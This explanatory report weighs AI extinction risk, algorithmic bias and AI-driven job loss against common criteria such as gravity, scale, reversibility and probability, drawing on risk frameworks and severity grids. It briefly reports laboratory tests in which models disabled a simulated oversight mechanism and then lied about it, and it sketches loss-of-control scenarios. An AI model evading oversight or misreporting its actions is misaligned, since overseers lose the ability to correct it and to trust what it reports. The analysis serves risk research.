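# Judging AI extinction risk, bias and job loss by common criteria

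## What would it mean to judge extinction, bias and job loss by the same criteria?

Artificial intelligence (AI) refers to computer systems that do work people otherwise do by thinking, such as reading medical scans, writing software or choosing tax returns to inspect. Critics warn of very different harms. Some fear that a future system could escape human control and cause human extinction. Others point to systems already in use that treat some groups of people worse than others, or to employers who cut staff because software can now do the work. Any government, company or charity with a limited budget has to choose which of these concerns to prioritize, so it compares them, usually without explaining how. A common framework would make the comparison explicit by asking how bad each harm is for each person affected, how many people it affects, whether it can be undone and how likely it is.

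### The three harms

An AI system is biased when it systematically treats some groups of people worse or is less accurate for them. Brauner and Chan (2023), in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, describe an American health system that wanted to allocate care according to need. Because need is hard to observe, its algorithm used health-care costs as a proxy. But American institutions had historically spent less on Black patients, so a Black patient appeared less needy than an equally ill white patient. The bias came from the data and didn't require anyone to intend it. Automated decisions can also cause harm on a national scale. The Dutch Tax and Customs Administration relied on AI-generated risk profiles when it wrongly accused families of fraud and demanded large sums back. Tens of thousands of families fell into poverty as a result.

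Labour displacement is the loss of jobs, pay or job quality because AI does work that people used to do. The most quoted American figures come from Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps dismissed workers find new jobs and counts the job cuts that employers announce. *Challenger Report* (Blumenfeld, 2026) puts the total for November 2026 at 75,321. Procter & Gamble, one of the companies planning cuts, intends to shrink its product-supply workforce by 20 to 30 per cent by 2030. Employers gave AI as the reason for 20,992 of the November cuts, or 28 per cent, and for 142,393 since January, according to *US-Arbeitsmarkt* (2026), a German market report on the same count. Technology companies no longer account for all the cuts attributed to AI. Andy Challenger, the firm's chief revenue officer, said in Inland News Today's *November layoffs highest in years, report says* (2026) that insurers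 and makers of consumer goods now tie AI and automation to their long-term plans.

The January-to-November figure is more than two and a half times the 54,836 cuts that employers attributed to AI in all of 2025. But Challenger counts announced cuts, which employers may not carry out, and takes the employer's word for the reason. In Outlook Business' *AI Overtakes All Other Reasons For US Job Cuts* (2026), the labour-market researcher Daniel Zhao pointed out that a company can attribute a layoff to AI when the real reason is something else, and Fabian Stephany suspected that some companies use AI as a good excuse. Total announced cuts, meanwhile, fell by 41 per cent from the year before.

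The national totals don't look like a wave of displacement either. The Los Angeles Times reported in *U.S. loses jobs, but unemployment falls to 4%* (2026) that unemployment fell to 4 per cent in November, the lowest since January 2025. The fall is less encouraging than it sounds, because payrolls shrank by 6,000 and 178,000 people left the workforce. But American employers laid off 1.6 million people in October alone, according to the official count in Missoula Current's *Job gains shrivel in November as people flee labor market* (2026), about eleven times the AI-related cuts that Challenger recorded in eleven months. The two counts measure different things, so the ratio is only a rough guide to scale.

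Research on employment supports the same conclusion. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the science by more than 100 experts, cites studies from Denmark and the United States that found no link between AI and overall employment. Other studies found that employment fell among early-career workers in the occupations most exposed to AI, while it held steady or rose among older workers in the same occupations. AI can also reduce pay. Four months after ChatGPT's release, the monthly earnings of writers on one online labour platform had dropped by 5.2 per cent. So AI has harmed some workers, but so far the harm has been too small to show in national employment. Economists disagree about whether it will stay small.

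Existential risk is the risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of most of humanity's potential. Catastrophic harm is very large, but humanity could recover from it. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) sets the threshold for catastrophe at about a tenth of the world's population affected, though other writers set it elsewhere.

Researchers have no past case of extinction by AI to cite, only a scenario called loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's command and people can regain control only by accepting extreme losses, or not at all. Bengio and colleagues name three conditions for it. The systems must be able to undermine human control, they must tend to use that ability harmfully, and people must deploy them where they have the opportunity. Laboratory tests have found crude versions of the ability. When researchers told models to achieve a goal "at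 all costs", some disabled a simulated oversight mechanism and then made false statements about what they had done.

Using evidence published before December 2025, Bengio and colleagues judged that the AI systems of the time could not bring about a loss of control. They also noted that the length of task AI agents can complete on their own had doubled about every seven months since 2019, so such a judgement goes out of date quickly. The experts they cite disagree widely about how likely the worst outcomes are. Some find extinction plausible, while others hold that AI will never acquire the necessary capabilities or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time.

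### Four kinds of framework

People who ask for a common framework may want a taxonomy, a shared set of criteria, a ranking, or a rule for dividing money and attention. Each of these requires more agreement than the one before, but people often switch between them without noticing.

A taxonomy sorts harms without saying which matters more. It requires people to agree only on what to call each harm and where one ends and the next begins. Even this has proved hard. In *The AI risk repository*, Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2026) found that researchers, policymakers and companies used the same word for different problems and different words for the same problem. To address this, they built the MIT AI Risk Repository, a public database of 1,725 risks from 74 earlier frameworks. An earlier version of the paper, Slattery, Saeri and colleagues' *The AI Risk Repository* (2024), explains the method.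 The team searched academic databases, asked the documents' authors to suggest others, and recorded each risk with a quotation and page number. They then took the existing classification that fitted best and changed it until it covered every risk they had collected.

The result sorts the same risks in two ways. The first is by cause, which covers whether a human or an AI system causes the risk, whether this is intentional, and whether it happens before or after the system goes into use. There is also a sorting by effect, with seven domains divided into 24 subdomains. Bias falls under "unfair discrimination and misrepresentation" and "unequal performance across groups". Job loss belongs mainly to "increased inequality and decline in employment quality". Extinction has no subdomain of its own, and the scenarios that lead to it fall mostly under AI pursuing its own goals and AI possessing dangerous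 capabilities.

The counts in such a database measure how often writers mention a risk, so they shouldn't be read as priorities. When the repository drew on 65 frameworks, 63 per cent of them covered unfair discrimination, 48 per cent covered AI pursuing its own goals and 41 per cent covered inequality and job quality. Exposure to toxic content made up 8 per cent of the individual risks listed and AI pursuing its own goals 7 per cent, but that doesn't make hate speech and profanity more important than human extinction. Slattery and colleagues suggest that users who want priorities add expert ratings, and the MIT AI Risk Initiative, which runs the repository, now publishes an expert view of which risks are the most severe.

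The *International AI Safety Report 2026* covers only "emerging risks", meaning those that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. Governments called for the series at a 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in Britain, and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs it. The 2025 edition addressed bias, but the 2026 edition drops it as a topic, along with privacy, copyright and environmental harm. Loss of control and labour markets remain, as two of eight risks grouped under malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. The executive summary describes the eight without ranking them, and the report makes no policy recommendations.

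Bengio and colleagues chose the subjects on which scientific understanding is thinnest, so their omission of bias doesn't mean that it matters less. They point readers elsewhere for the rest, including to a United Nations panel. Still, the choice of subjects directs attention. A minister who reads only this report will learn a good deal about loss of control and very little about discrimination. The governments behind the report also wanted institutions to be able to act on risks "in proportion to their severity and likelihood", which requires criteria as well as a list, and probably a ranking.

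Judging extinction, bias and job loss by the same criteria would mean agreeing on which features of a harm count and describing each harm by them. Grey and Segerie use how widely a harm spreads and whether humanity can recover from it. They place biased hiring and lending among individual and local risks, class mass unemployment that destabilises whole economies as catastrophic, and rank extinction highest. Job loss has no fixed position on this scale because it can mean anything from a few thousand announced cuts to the collapse of paid work. Comparing it with bias or extinction means little until someone specifies how much job loss they have in mind.

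Criteria alone can settle some comparisons between harms, but not all. Grey and Segerie reproduce a grid by the philosopher Nick Bostrom that classifies harms by scale and gravity. Scale runs from a single person to nearly all future generations. Gravity is how bad the harm is for each person affected, from imperceptible through endurable to crushing. If one harm is greater than another in both scale and gravity, it is plainly worse. But the grid can't rank a patient's death for lack of care against a small pay cut for everyone on earth, because the death is graver and the pay cut affects more people.

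A ranking has to produce an order even there, so it requires agreement on how much each criterion weighs, and also on probability. The usual way to account for probability is to calculate expected harm by multiplying the size of each possible outcome by its probability and adding up the results. Suppose, with invented figures, that harm A is certain to kill 10,000 people, while harm B has one chance in a thousand of killing all 8 billion people alive and otherwise does nothing.

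- Harm A: 1 × 10,000 = 10,000 expected deaths
- Harm B: (0.001 × 8,000,000,000) + (0.999 × 0) = 8,000,000 expected deaths

B comes out 800 times worse. The two are equally bad if the probability of B is one in 800,000, and A is worse if it is lower. Two people can therefore agree on how bad extinction would be and still rank it differently, because one puts its probability above that threshold and the other below it, and no record of past cases can settle who is right. The calculation also depends on unstated value judgments. It counts only people now alive, and including those who would otherwise have been born would make B vastly worse. Since the main harm from bias or job loss is seldom death, including either one requires deciding, for example, how many families in poverty are as bad as one death.

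Dividing money and attention also requires an estimate of tractability, which is how much of a problem a given extra effort would remove. On the same figures, B ranks far above A, but a fund might be able to afford only one of two programmes. The first would save 5,000 of the people whom A would kill. The second would lower the probability of B by one in ten million, preventing 800 expected deaths. The fund would do better to spend on A, even though it is the lower-ranked harm. A sufficiently effective programme against B would reverse that result. A real fund would also have to ask what others already pay for, and whether the people who bear the harm have had a say.

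### The dispute over priorities

Two overlapping research communities study these harms. The AI ethics community focuses mostly on injustice and present harm, and the AI safety community mostly on dangerous capabilities and loss of control. A one-sentence declaration brought their disagreement into public view on 30 May 2023. The Center for AI Safety announced in its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) that leading scientists and executives had signed the declaration, which said that "the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside dangers such as pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, both winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, but not Meta's leaders.

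The sentence compares extinction with pandemics and nuclear war and does not mention bias or jobs. Its preamble did refer to a "broad spectrum of important and urgent risks from AI", as DW reported in *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023), and the press release called it crucial to address the harms that people already feel. The Los Angeles Times, in *Big names in AI warn of risk of extinction from technology* (2023), asked in its headline whether the warning was a marketing ploy. Brauner and Chan, who had helped to draft the statement and collect signatures, more often heard the complaint that talk of extinction distracts from present harms. Whether it does is an empirical question, but the complaint makes sense even without an answer. Calling a risk a "priority" is a claim about where money and attention should go, and people who had agreed only on a list of concerns now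 saw some of the field's most powerful figures putting one of them forward.

In reply, Brauner and Chan argued that the harms share root causes. Engineers do not know how to build systems that reliably behave as intended. The health-care algorithm went wrong for this reason, and a far more capable system might too. Competition and weak accountability also push organisations to deploy systems before anyone has checked them properly, as when the Dutch tax authority automated in the name of efficiency. If so, some remedies address the concerns of both camps. Independent audits have already exposed bias in facial recognition and might one day expose a system that subverts human control.

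Brauner and Chan are persuasive about audits but say less about everything else. Harms that share causes may still need different remedies, and they concede that work on present harms sometimes differs from work on extinction. Their essay hardly covers job loss as a harm in its own right, and they mention the replacement of human labour mainly as a step by which people might lose control. They want more public money for making AI safer and for studying its effects on society, but they do not propose how to split it.

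## Which criteria apply to every kind of AI harm?

Extinction, bias and job loss can be ranked together only by criteria that make sense for all three. Published lists share four criteria: gravity, scale, reversibility and probability. These predate the debate about AI and come from human rights policy, philosophy and the study of environmental and technological hazards. Each field has its own names for them and rules for using them.

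### Where the criteria come from

Under the United Nations' *Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights*, a company should judge how severe its effects on people are by their "scale, scope and irremediable character". The UN Human Rights Council endorsed the principles in June 2011, and lawmakers and AI companies have since adopted versions of this test. OpenAI, for example, considers whether a harm would be irremediable.

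*The Corporate Responsibility to Respect Human Rights* (2012), the United Nations' official guide to the principles, defines scale as the gravity of an impact and scope as the number of people it affects, now or later. An impact is irremediable to the extent that nobody can restore the people affected to a position at least equivalent to their earlier one. Money counts as a remedy only to the extent that it does this. A harm needs only one of the three features to be severe, so a single wrongful death qualifies.

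Under Principle 24, a company that can't address all its impacts at once should start with those "that are most severe or where delayed response would make them irremediable", then move to the next most severe until it has dealt with them all. The United Nations points out that international law puts no human right above another, so the order depends on how badly people are hurt, not on which right is at stake. Discrimination, loss of work and loss of life can therefore go on one list.

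Probability gets less weight in human rights work than in a calculation of expected harm. Ordinary risk management treats the probability and severity of a potential harm as primary factors. According to a United Nations guide, severity should dominate when the harm is to human rights, and a low probability can't by itself justify giving a severe harm lower priority. A company that accepted this could not dismiss a catastrophic AI failure merely because it was improbable. But the guide sets no minimum probability. Taken literally, its rule could keep a company working on one-in-a-trillion disasters while smaller, certain harms continued, so anyone who applies it also needs to set a minimum level of plausibility.

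Of the three AI harms, the test suits bias best. The United Nations includes systematic discrimination among the gross abuses that always take priority. However, it notes that international law has no uniform definition of such abuses, and few people would count every inaccurate model as one. Job loss fits less well. The right to work is recognised, but it has never guaranteed anyone a particular job, so a lawful redundancy may not infringe it. As for extinction, a company applying Principle 24 judges severity relative to the other impacts it has identified. A firm that sells hiring software would compare its biased rejections with its other effects on people, and would probably never consider extinction. The test therefore ranks harms within each company, not across society.

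The grid of scale and gravity that Grey and Segerie apply to AI dates from Bostrom's 2013 paper *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, which also treats probability as a third variable. Bostrom calls gravity "severity" and scale "scope", and he divides scope into five levels: personal, local, global, trans-generational (numerous generations) and pan-generational (all or almost all future generations). A stolen car is personal and endurable, a fatal car crash is personal and crushing, a recession in one country is local and endurable, and an existential risk is pan-generational and crushing. A biased loan refusal would belong near the stolen car, and a wave of layoffs near the recession.

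Bostrom simplifies by assuming that a future life is worth as much as a present one. If a billion people can live on Earth at a time and the planet stays habitable for another billion years, at least 10<sup>16</sup> lives of normal length are still to come, more than a million times the number of people alive today. Extinction then far outweighs any other harm on the grid. Someone who thinks we owe less to people who may never exist can use the same grid and will find the gap much smaller, though extinction would still kill everyone now alive.

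Andreas Klinke and Ortwin Renn, who study how societies handle hazards, published a longer list in 2002, in *A New Approach to Risk Evaluation and Management*. They had environmental and technological dangers in mind and thought that the extent of damage and its probability gave too thin a description of them. They added seven more criteria:

- Incertitude: how unsure experts are about the damage and its probability.
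- Ubiquity: how widely the damage spreads geographically.
- Persistency: how long the damage lasts.
- Reversibility: whether anyone can restore the situation that existed before.
- Delay effect: how much time passes between the cause and the damage.
- Violation of equity: how far the people who bear the risk differ from those who enjoy the benefits.
- Potential of mobilisation: how likely the risk is to provoke social conflict and protest.

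Uncertainty matters most when the estimated probability is very small because, as Bostrom explains, an analysis that finds a disaster almost impossible may itself be wrong. Suppose the analysis puts the probability at one in a million, but there is one chance in a thousand that it contains a serious mistake and the true probability is one in a hundred. The overall probability is then (0.999 × 0.000001) + (0.001 × 0.01), or about 11 in a million, and nearly all of it comes from the possible mistake. This objection applies to confident claims that AI could never cause extinction. It applies less to estimates of bias, because auditors can count the errors of a system already in use.

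### Why reversibility counts separately from size

A permanent harm is usually bigger than a temporary one because it lasts longer. Reversibility also matters for a reason separate from size, so it needs its own criterion. Economists found this reason while studying whether to build on wilderness. Development destroys the wilderness for good, whereas preserving it leaves the choice open until people know more about what it is worth. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, showed that in important cases uncertainty about environmental costs lowers the net benefits of an activity, so an efficient policy would generally restrict it somewhat. The argument applies even to a planner who doesn't dislike risk and cares only about average outcomes.

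A small example shows how the argument applies to AI. A system yields a benefit of 10 in each of two periods. With probability 0.2 it also does harm of 40 per period, and at the start nobody knows whether it will. One period of use is therefore worth 10 − (0.2 × 40) = 2 on average. The value of each course of action is as follows:

- Deploy now, with the option to withdraw: the first period is worth 2. By its end the operator has seen whether the system does harm and keeps it only if it does not, so the second period is worth 0.8 × 10 = 8. The total is 10.
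- Deploy now, with no way to withdraw: each period is worth 2, and the total is 4.
- Wait one period for a test that reveals the truth: the first period is worth nothing, and the second is worth 0.8 × 10 = 8. The total is 8.

An operator who can withdraw the system should deploy it now, because deploying is worth 10 and waiting is worth 8. If the operator can't withdraw it, deploying is worth only 4, so waiting is better. The harm per period and its probability are the same in both cases, so the choice changes only because the second deployment is irreversible. A checklist based only on the size and probability of the harm would miss this difference, though a full calculation that included every later decision would account for it.

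Reversibility decides whether to deploy or wait only when the probability of harm is between one in seven and one in four. Below that range, deploying now is better even if nobody can withdraw the system, because the benefit lost by waiting outweighs the danger. Waiting is better above that range, even if the system is easy to withdraw. Waiting may also do permanent damage. If the system would have detected fatal illnesses, some patients will die while testing delays its use, and the calculation should include their deaths.

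*On option values in environmental and resource economics* (Traeger, 2014) separates two "values of waiting" that also appear in the example: the value of learning, given that one waits, and the net value of waiting. Without any test, an operator who waited would deploy blindly in the second period and gain 2 on average. The test raises this to 8, so learning is worth 6, which economists call the quasi-option value. But the operator gives up a period of use worth 2 by waiting, so the net benefit of a pause is only 4 compared with deploying irreversibly now.

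The OECD's chapter *Quasi-option value* points out that delay gains nothing if the ignorance can't be resolved. In the example, if the test is useless, waiting is worth 2 and deploying now is worth 4, so it is better to deploy now, even though that is irreversible. A proposal to delay a powerful AI system is therefore much stronger if its supporters can name the experiment that would tell a safe system from a dangerous one. A test might reveal very little if the model can defeat it, as some models have already defeated simulated oversight.

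If the harm is extinction, an operator can't follow the first of the three courses (deploy, observe the harm and withdraw), because nobody would be left to withdraw the system. Grey and Segerie conclude that existential risks require prevention, since humanity can't learn from a failure of this kind. That is a good reason to test before deployment, but how long to wait still depends on the probability of disaster and on what people give up in the meantime.

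### Correcting the system and restoring the person

People often call a harm reversible when they mean only that someone can fix the software. Correcting the American health-care algorithm would give later patients a fairer assessment, but it would not help a patient whose disease had advanced while the old version was running. The Dutch tax authority could stop using its risk profiles and return the money, but it could not undo the years that families had spent in poverty. If a court detains someone because of a faulty risk score, even a quick correction to the score does not restore the time already spent in prison.

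The option to withdraw is worth much less when the damage to people lasts. Suppose the operator in the example can switch the system off after one period, but anyone it has harmed suffers just as much in the second. Deploying now is still worth 2 in the first period. In the second, continuing expected harm of 0.2 × 40 = 8 cancels the expected benefit of 8. The total falls from 10 to 2, so waiting, which is worth 8, becomes the better choice even though the system itself is fully reversible. Developers who argue for early deployment because they can roll a system back must therefore also consider whether its harm would last.

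A society can also recover from a harm even if the people harmed do not. Grey and Segerie list the Black Death, which killed a third of Europe, and the 1918 influenza pandemic, which killed 50 to 100 million people, as historical catastrophes. Both count as recoverable because civilisation continued. Under the human rights definition, which concerns the people affected, both were as irremediable as a harm can be. Calling a harm reversible therefore means little without specifying who or what would recover.

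Job loss is the hardest of the three to classify as reversible or irreversible. People find new jobs and employers sometimes rehire, but delay can make the harm harder to remedy. The United Nations gives the example of a company that unfairly dismisses workers and takes too long to put it right. The workers may have to move away for other work, which makes reinstating them more difficult. The classic study of workers who never get their jobs back is *Earnings Losses of Displaced Workers*, published in 1993 by Louis Jacobson, Robert LaLonde and Daniel Sullivan. It used administrative records from Pennsylvania to follow people who left a firm in distress after working for the same employer for at least six years. In the long term, these workers lost an average of 25 per cent of their earnings per year, and the losses began before they left.

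The same layoff can cost an equally skilled worker twice as much in a slump. In *Recessions and the Costs of Job Loss* (2011), Steven Davis and Till von Wachter added up the earnings that American men lost over the 20 years after mass layoffs ended their established jobs. The average loss was equal to 1.4 years of earlier earnings if national unemployment was below 6 per cent at the time of the layoff, and 2.8 years if it was above 8 per cent.

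Neither study concerns AI, and both follow people with settled careers. The clearest employment effects of AI so far are among young workers in exposed occupations, who may have trouble getting hired in the first place. The closest evidence comes from people who graduate in a recession. Philip Oreopoulos, von Wachter and Andrew Heisz found in 2012 that such graduates in Canada earned less for about ten years, though many gradually caught up by moving to better employers. AI could do more lasting damage than a recession if it eliminates an occupation, because demand for that work would not recover, or less if it creates comparable work nearby. For now, displacement can fairly be called partly reversible, since most people work again but many never regain what they lost.

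### Where the criteria overlap

Several of the criteria overlap. Death is the gravest harm partly because it is permanent, so a scheme that gives it the top score for both gravity and irreversibility counts its permanence twice. For example, if harms are rated from 1 to 5 on each criterion, one that kills 100 people might score 5 for gravity and 2 for scale, while one that deprives 100,000 people of a year's income might score 3 for gravity and 4 for scale. Both total 7. Adding a score for irreversibility, with 5 for the deaths and 2 for the lost income, puts the deaths ahead by 12 to 9. That ranking may be right, but the added score contains no new information about either harm.

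Bostrom avoids double counting by leaving reversibility off his grid. Both axes already account for permanence, because he defines a crushing harm as one that causes death or a permanent and drastic fall in quality of life, and because the higher levels of scope count the generations affected. An analyst who added reversibility as a third axis would penalise extinction for its permanence a third time. The human rights test avoids double counting by not adding scores. The United Nations acknowledges that harms with greater gravity or more victims are often harder to remedy, but a harm needs only one severe feature to count as severe.

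Klinke and Renn list persistency and reversibility as separate criteria, and a harm can rate high on both. A false fraud record can damage someone's credit for decades, even though an official could delete it in a minute. An assessor can keep gravity, persistency and reversibility separate by first rating the gravity of one year of the harm, then estimating how many years it would last if nobody intervened, and finally estimating how much of it an intervention could still undo. Irreversible decisions also remove the chance to learn and change course, a loss that Arrow and Fisher identified. This loss results from the decision itself and isn't part of any one victim's suffering, so including it doesn't count that suffering twice.

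### What severity, scale and reversibility leave out

These three criteria alone can't detect bias. Suppose a benefits office uses software to assess 10,000 people, and it wrongly refuses 500 of them. If the errors fall evenly, everyone has a 5 per cent chance of a wrongful refusal. But if 400 of the errors fall on a minority of 1,000 people, members of that minority face a 40 per cent chance and everyone else about 1 per cent. The refusals are equally grave, equally numerous and equally reversible on appeal in both cases, so the discrimination shows up only in how the errors are distributed.

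Klinke and Renn's "violation of equity" criterion covers a different kind of unfairness, in which some people get the benefits while others bear the risks. A common complaint about job loss is that the employer keeps the savings while the dismissed worker bears the cost. The criterion also applies to existential risk, since a few companies would collect much of the early profit from a system that endangered everyone. Comparing victims with one another gives an odd result for extinction, which would treat all groups alike. Distribution is therefore useful only in addition to the size of the harm. The United Nations accounts for distribution by asking companies to consider vulnerable and marginalised groups when they decide what to address first, since a delayed response may hurt those groups disproportionately.

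Most lists of criteria omit consent. If two patients suffer the same injury from equally dangerous operations, but only one agreed to the risk, most people think the other has an additional complaint. The United Nations comes closest to including consent, with a duty for companies to consult the people they may affect, or credible independent experts if that is impossible. A trade union can negotiate over automation for its members. Rejected applicants can't object to assessment by software if they don't know it happened. Extinction would affect all of humanity, including people not yet born, and no company could ask them all. Neither public protest nor Klinke and Renn's potential of mobilisation is a good substitute for consent, because people can protest only about harms they have noticed.

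A long delay between cause and damage matters because it hides the harm until it is too late to respond. Suppose the operator in the earlier example can withdraw the system, but the harm becomes visible only after the second period has ended. The operator then learns nothing from the first period. A further period still looks worth 2 on average, so the operator continues, and the total is 4, the same as if withdrawal were impossible. Delay can therefore make a reversible deployment irreversible in practice. Bias often works this way, since a person who receives a refusal rarely sees how the system treated anyone else. Principle 24 deals with a different delay, the time a company takes to respond, but a company can respond quickly only to harms it knows about.

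The table applies the criteria to one specific case of each harm, because "bias" and "job loss" each cover too many different cases to rate as a whole.

| Criterion | Bias: a health-care algorithm underrates Black patients' needs | Job loss: an employer replaces long-serving staff with AI | Existential risk: loss of control ends in extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gravity | From minor to fatal, depending on the care missed | Serious, sometimes the end of a career | Death |
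| Scale | The Black patients whom the system assesses | The dismissed staff and their families | Everyone alive, and on some views all future generations |
| Reversibility for the system | High: engineers can change what it measures | Moderate: the employer may be able to rehire | None |
| Reversibility for the person | Low where health has suffered | Partial: earnings often stay lower | None |
| Persistence | As long as the system runs, and longer for lost health | Years, sometimes decades | Permanent |
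| Delay before the harm shows | Often long, because patients can't compare their treatment | Short for dismissals, longer for careers | Unknown |
| Distribution | One group bears the errors | Staff bear the cost and the employer keeps the savings | Everyone bears the risk and a few companies profit first |
| Consent | None: patients seldom know | Little, unless a union can negotiate | None |
| Probability | Has already happened | Has already happened, future extent disputed | No past case, estimates vary widely |

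Extinction is at least as bad as the other two cases in gravity, scale, reversibility and persistence, so it would be the worst outcome under any weighting of these criteria. Disagreement about its priority must come from its probability or tractability, or from a view that unfairness and lack of consent matter more than size. Neither bias nor job loss is always worse than the other. Bias is graver when a biased assessment leads to a patient's death, but less grave when it only delays a routine appointment and the job loss ends a career.

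## Can deaths, discrimination and lost income be measured on one scale?

The criteria of gravity, scale and reversibility are enough to show that extinction would be worse than a round of layoffs, but not to work out how many biased refusals are as bad as one death. That requires a common scale, usually a severity grid, which is a table with a column for each kind of harm and a row for each level of severity. Harms in the same row should be about equally bad, so a row that contains both 50 deaths and a loss of $50 million sets a rough exchange rate between lives and money. A 2026 survey in which 272 experts rated 24 AI risks relied on such a grid. The grid's exchange rates vary from row to row, and the researchers who built it admit that harms in the same row may not be equally bad.

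### How researchers built the grid

The first step was to decide what counts as a harm. *Adding Structure to AI Harm* (Hoffmann and Frase, 2023) set out the AI Harm Framework of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University. CSET staff had by then annotated about 100 reports of AI incidents. Under the framework, an AI harm requires an AI system, a person or thing that is harmed, a harm that has occurred or could occur, and a direct link between the system and the harm. The link is direct if the harm would not have happened had the system behaved differently or not been involved. A self-driving Uber car's fatal collision with a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018 counts because the car's model was slow to recognise a jaywalker as a pedestrian. A driverless train's crash into a wall in Delhi in 2017 doesn't count because staff had failed to deploy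 the train's brakes.

Hoffmann and Frase then divide harms into tangible and intangible. A third party can observe and verify a tangible harm, such as a broken arm, a damaged car or lost income. Nobody can directly observe an intangible harm, such as discrimination or a violation of rights, although its causes and consequences may be plain. The Dutch benefits scandal involved both kinds. Families fell into debt, and the model disproportionately flagged immigrant families as suspect because it treated a second nationality as a risk factor. CSET's annotators agreed most readily about deaths and disagreed more often about intangible harm. In one of their cases, an automatic camera at a Scottish football match kept following a referee's bald head instead of the ball. Some people would call the effect on fans disappointment, and others would call it emotional distress.

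The framework also separates harm that has occurred from harm that may occur. If a self-driving car runs a red light and hits a pedestrian, that is a harm event. If the pedestrian jumps clear, it is a near miss. If the crossing is empty, the fault is still a "harm issue" because it could injure someone later. Lost income is tangible and has already occurred. Discrimination has also occurred, but it is intangible. Extinction would be tangible, but so far it is only a possibility. A common scale therefore has to compare harms that people can count with harms they can't, and past events with forecasts.

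CSET left severity for later work, which the researcher Simon Mylius then did. He wrote a severity scale for each of ten categories of harm, five tangible and five intangible, with measurable criteria where he could find them. *Scalable AI Incident Classification* (Mylius, 2025) describes how a language model applied the scales to the AI Incident Database, a public collection of incident reports. The model summarised each incident and listed its harms, then rated their severity from the list alone, because commentary in the original reports had led to wrong ratings. Spot checks suggested that about a fifth of incidents had a rating one or two points away from a human's, most often in the categories that rely on verbal descriptions. Mylius warned that he was not claiming levels in different categories were equivalent, so the scales show that a 4 for privacy is worse than a 3 for privacy, but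 not how either compares with deaths.

Saeri, Graham and colleagues introduced the equivalence in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026). They ran a Delphi study, which puts the same questions to experts in several anonymous rounds and shows them one another's reasons in between. To get one severity rating for each risk, whatever kind of harm it might cause, they arranged the ten categories side by side under five shared levels. Experts divided 100 points among the levels to show how likely each was over the next five years. If a risk could cause several kinds of harm, they had to use the highest level that applied, according to MIT FutureTech, the research group behind the study. The table paraphrases four of the ten columns.

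| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss | Differential treatment | Privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Negligible | Minor injuries at most | Under $10,000 | None, or noticeable bias | None, or a contained leak of basic data |
| 2 Minor | Moderate or severe injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million | Clear or systemic discrimination | Identifiable data on up to 1,000 people |
| 3 Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | Widespread or institutionalised discrimination | Identifiable data on up to 1 million people |
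| 4 Severe | Mass casualties, up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion | Systemic oppression, up to apartheid-like conditions | Data on more than 1 million people, up to a collapse of privacy across a society |
| 5 Catastrophic | More than 1 million deaths, or a threat to humanity's existence | $100 billion to more than $10 trillion | Systemic oppression worldwide | A total surveillance state, or a global loss of privacy |

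The other six columns cover infrastructure, property, the environment, toxic content, human and civil rights, and democratic norms. Job loss has no column, so lost wages have to go under financial loss. Psychological harm has no column either, so the columns leave out much of what people experience when they lose a career or suffer discrimination.

### The exchange rates the grid implies

Once ratings from different columns feed into one ranking, each row works as an exchange rate, whether or not anyone intended it. Dividing the smallest financial loss at each level by the smallest number of deaths gives a price per death, if "casualties" means deaths:

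- Substantial: $1 million ÷ 1 death = $1 million per death
- Severe: $100 million ÷ 100 deaths = $1 million per death
- Catastrophic: $100 billion ÷ 1 million deaths = $100,000 per death

A death therefore counts a tenth as much in the largest disasters as in smaller ones. Nobody argued for this weighting, and it is hard to think of a reason for it.

Both prices are low by the standards of American regulators, who use a "value of a statistical life" to decide whether a safety measure is worth its cost. The current value is $14.2 million in the US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021, updated March 2026). It reflects what people will pay to reduce small risks to their own lives. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,420 to avoid a one-in-10,000 chance of death, together they would pay $14.2 million to prevent one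 expected death. At that rate, a million deaths are as bad as a loss of $14.2 trillion, which is 142 times the grid's threshold of $100 billion. A loss of $100 billion is as bad as about 7,000 deaths, a toll that counts only as severe on the grid.

Financial harms can thus reach the top level much more easily than deaths can. If one million workers each lose $50,000 a year for two years, they lose $100 billion in total, which puts the harm at the same level as human extinction. American employers typically lay off more people than that in a month, although many of those workers find new jobs well within two years. The grid also describes a loss of this size as "economic collapse", but $100 billion is less than half of one per cent of what the United States produces in a year. An expert would therefore rate the layoffs as catastrophic if they used the dollar figure, but not if they used the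 description.

If only 500,000 workers lose their pay, the total is $50 billion, which falls in a gap between the severe and catastrophic levels. Saeri and colleagues originally set the catastrophic threshold at $10 billion. They raised it to $100 billion after a trial with six experts, partly because some risks already did more than $10 billion of damage a year. The severe level still ended at $10 billion, and they decided against adding another level because it would make the survey more tiring without much gain in precision. Anyone who expects a loss in the gap has to round it up or down.

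Adding up dollars also hides how badly each person fares. A loss of $100 billion could mean two years' pay for a million workers or $12.50 for everyone on earth, and both belong in the same cell of the grid. The grid also has no rule for whether gains offset losses. An employer that replaces staff with software saves the wages that the staff lose. One expert in the study raised the same problem about systems that work less well for some groups, since some companies would profit from the errors.

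The top level, by contrast, is too wide. About 8 billion people are alive, so extinction would kill roughly 8,000 times as many as the smallest disaster in the same cell. Ratings on this grid don't distinguish a terrible epidemic from the end of humanity, so they are of little use for deciding how much existential risk should matter compared with catastrophes people could recover from.

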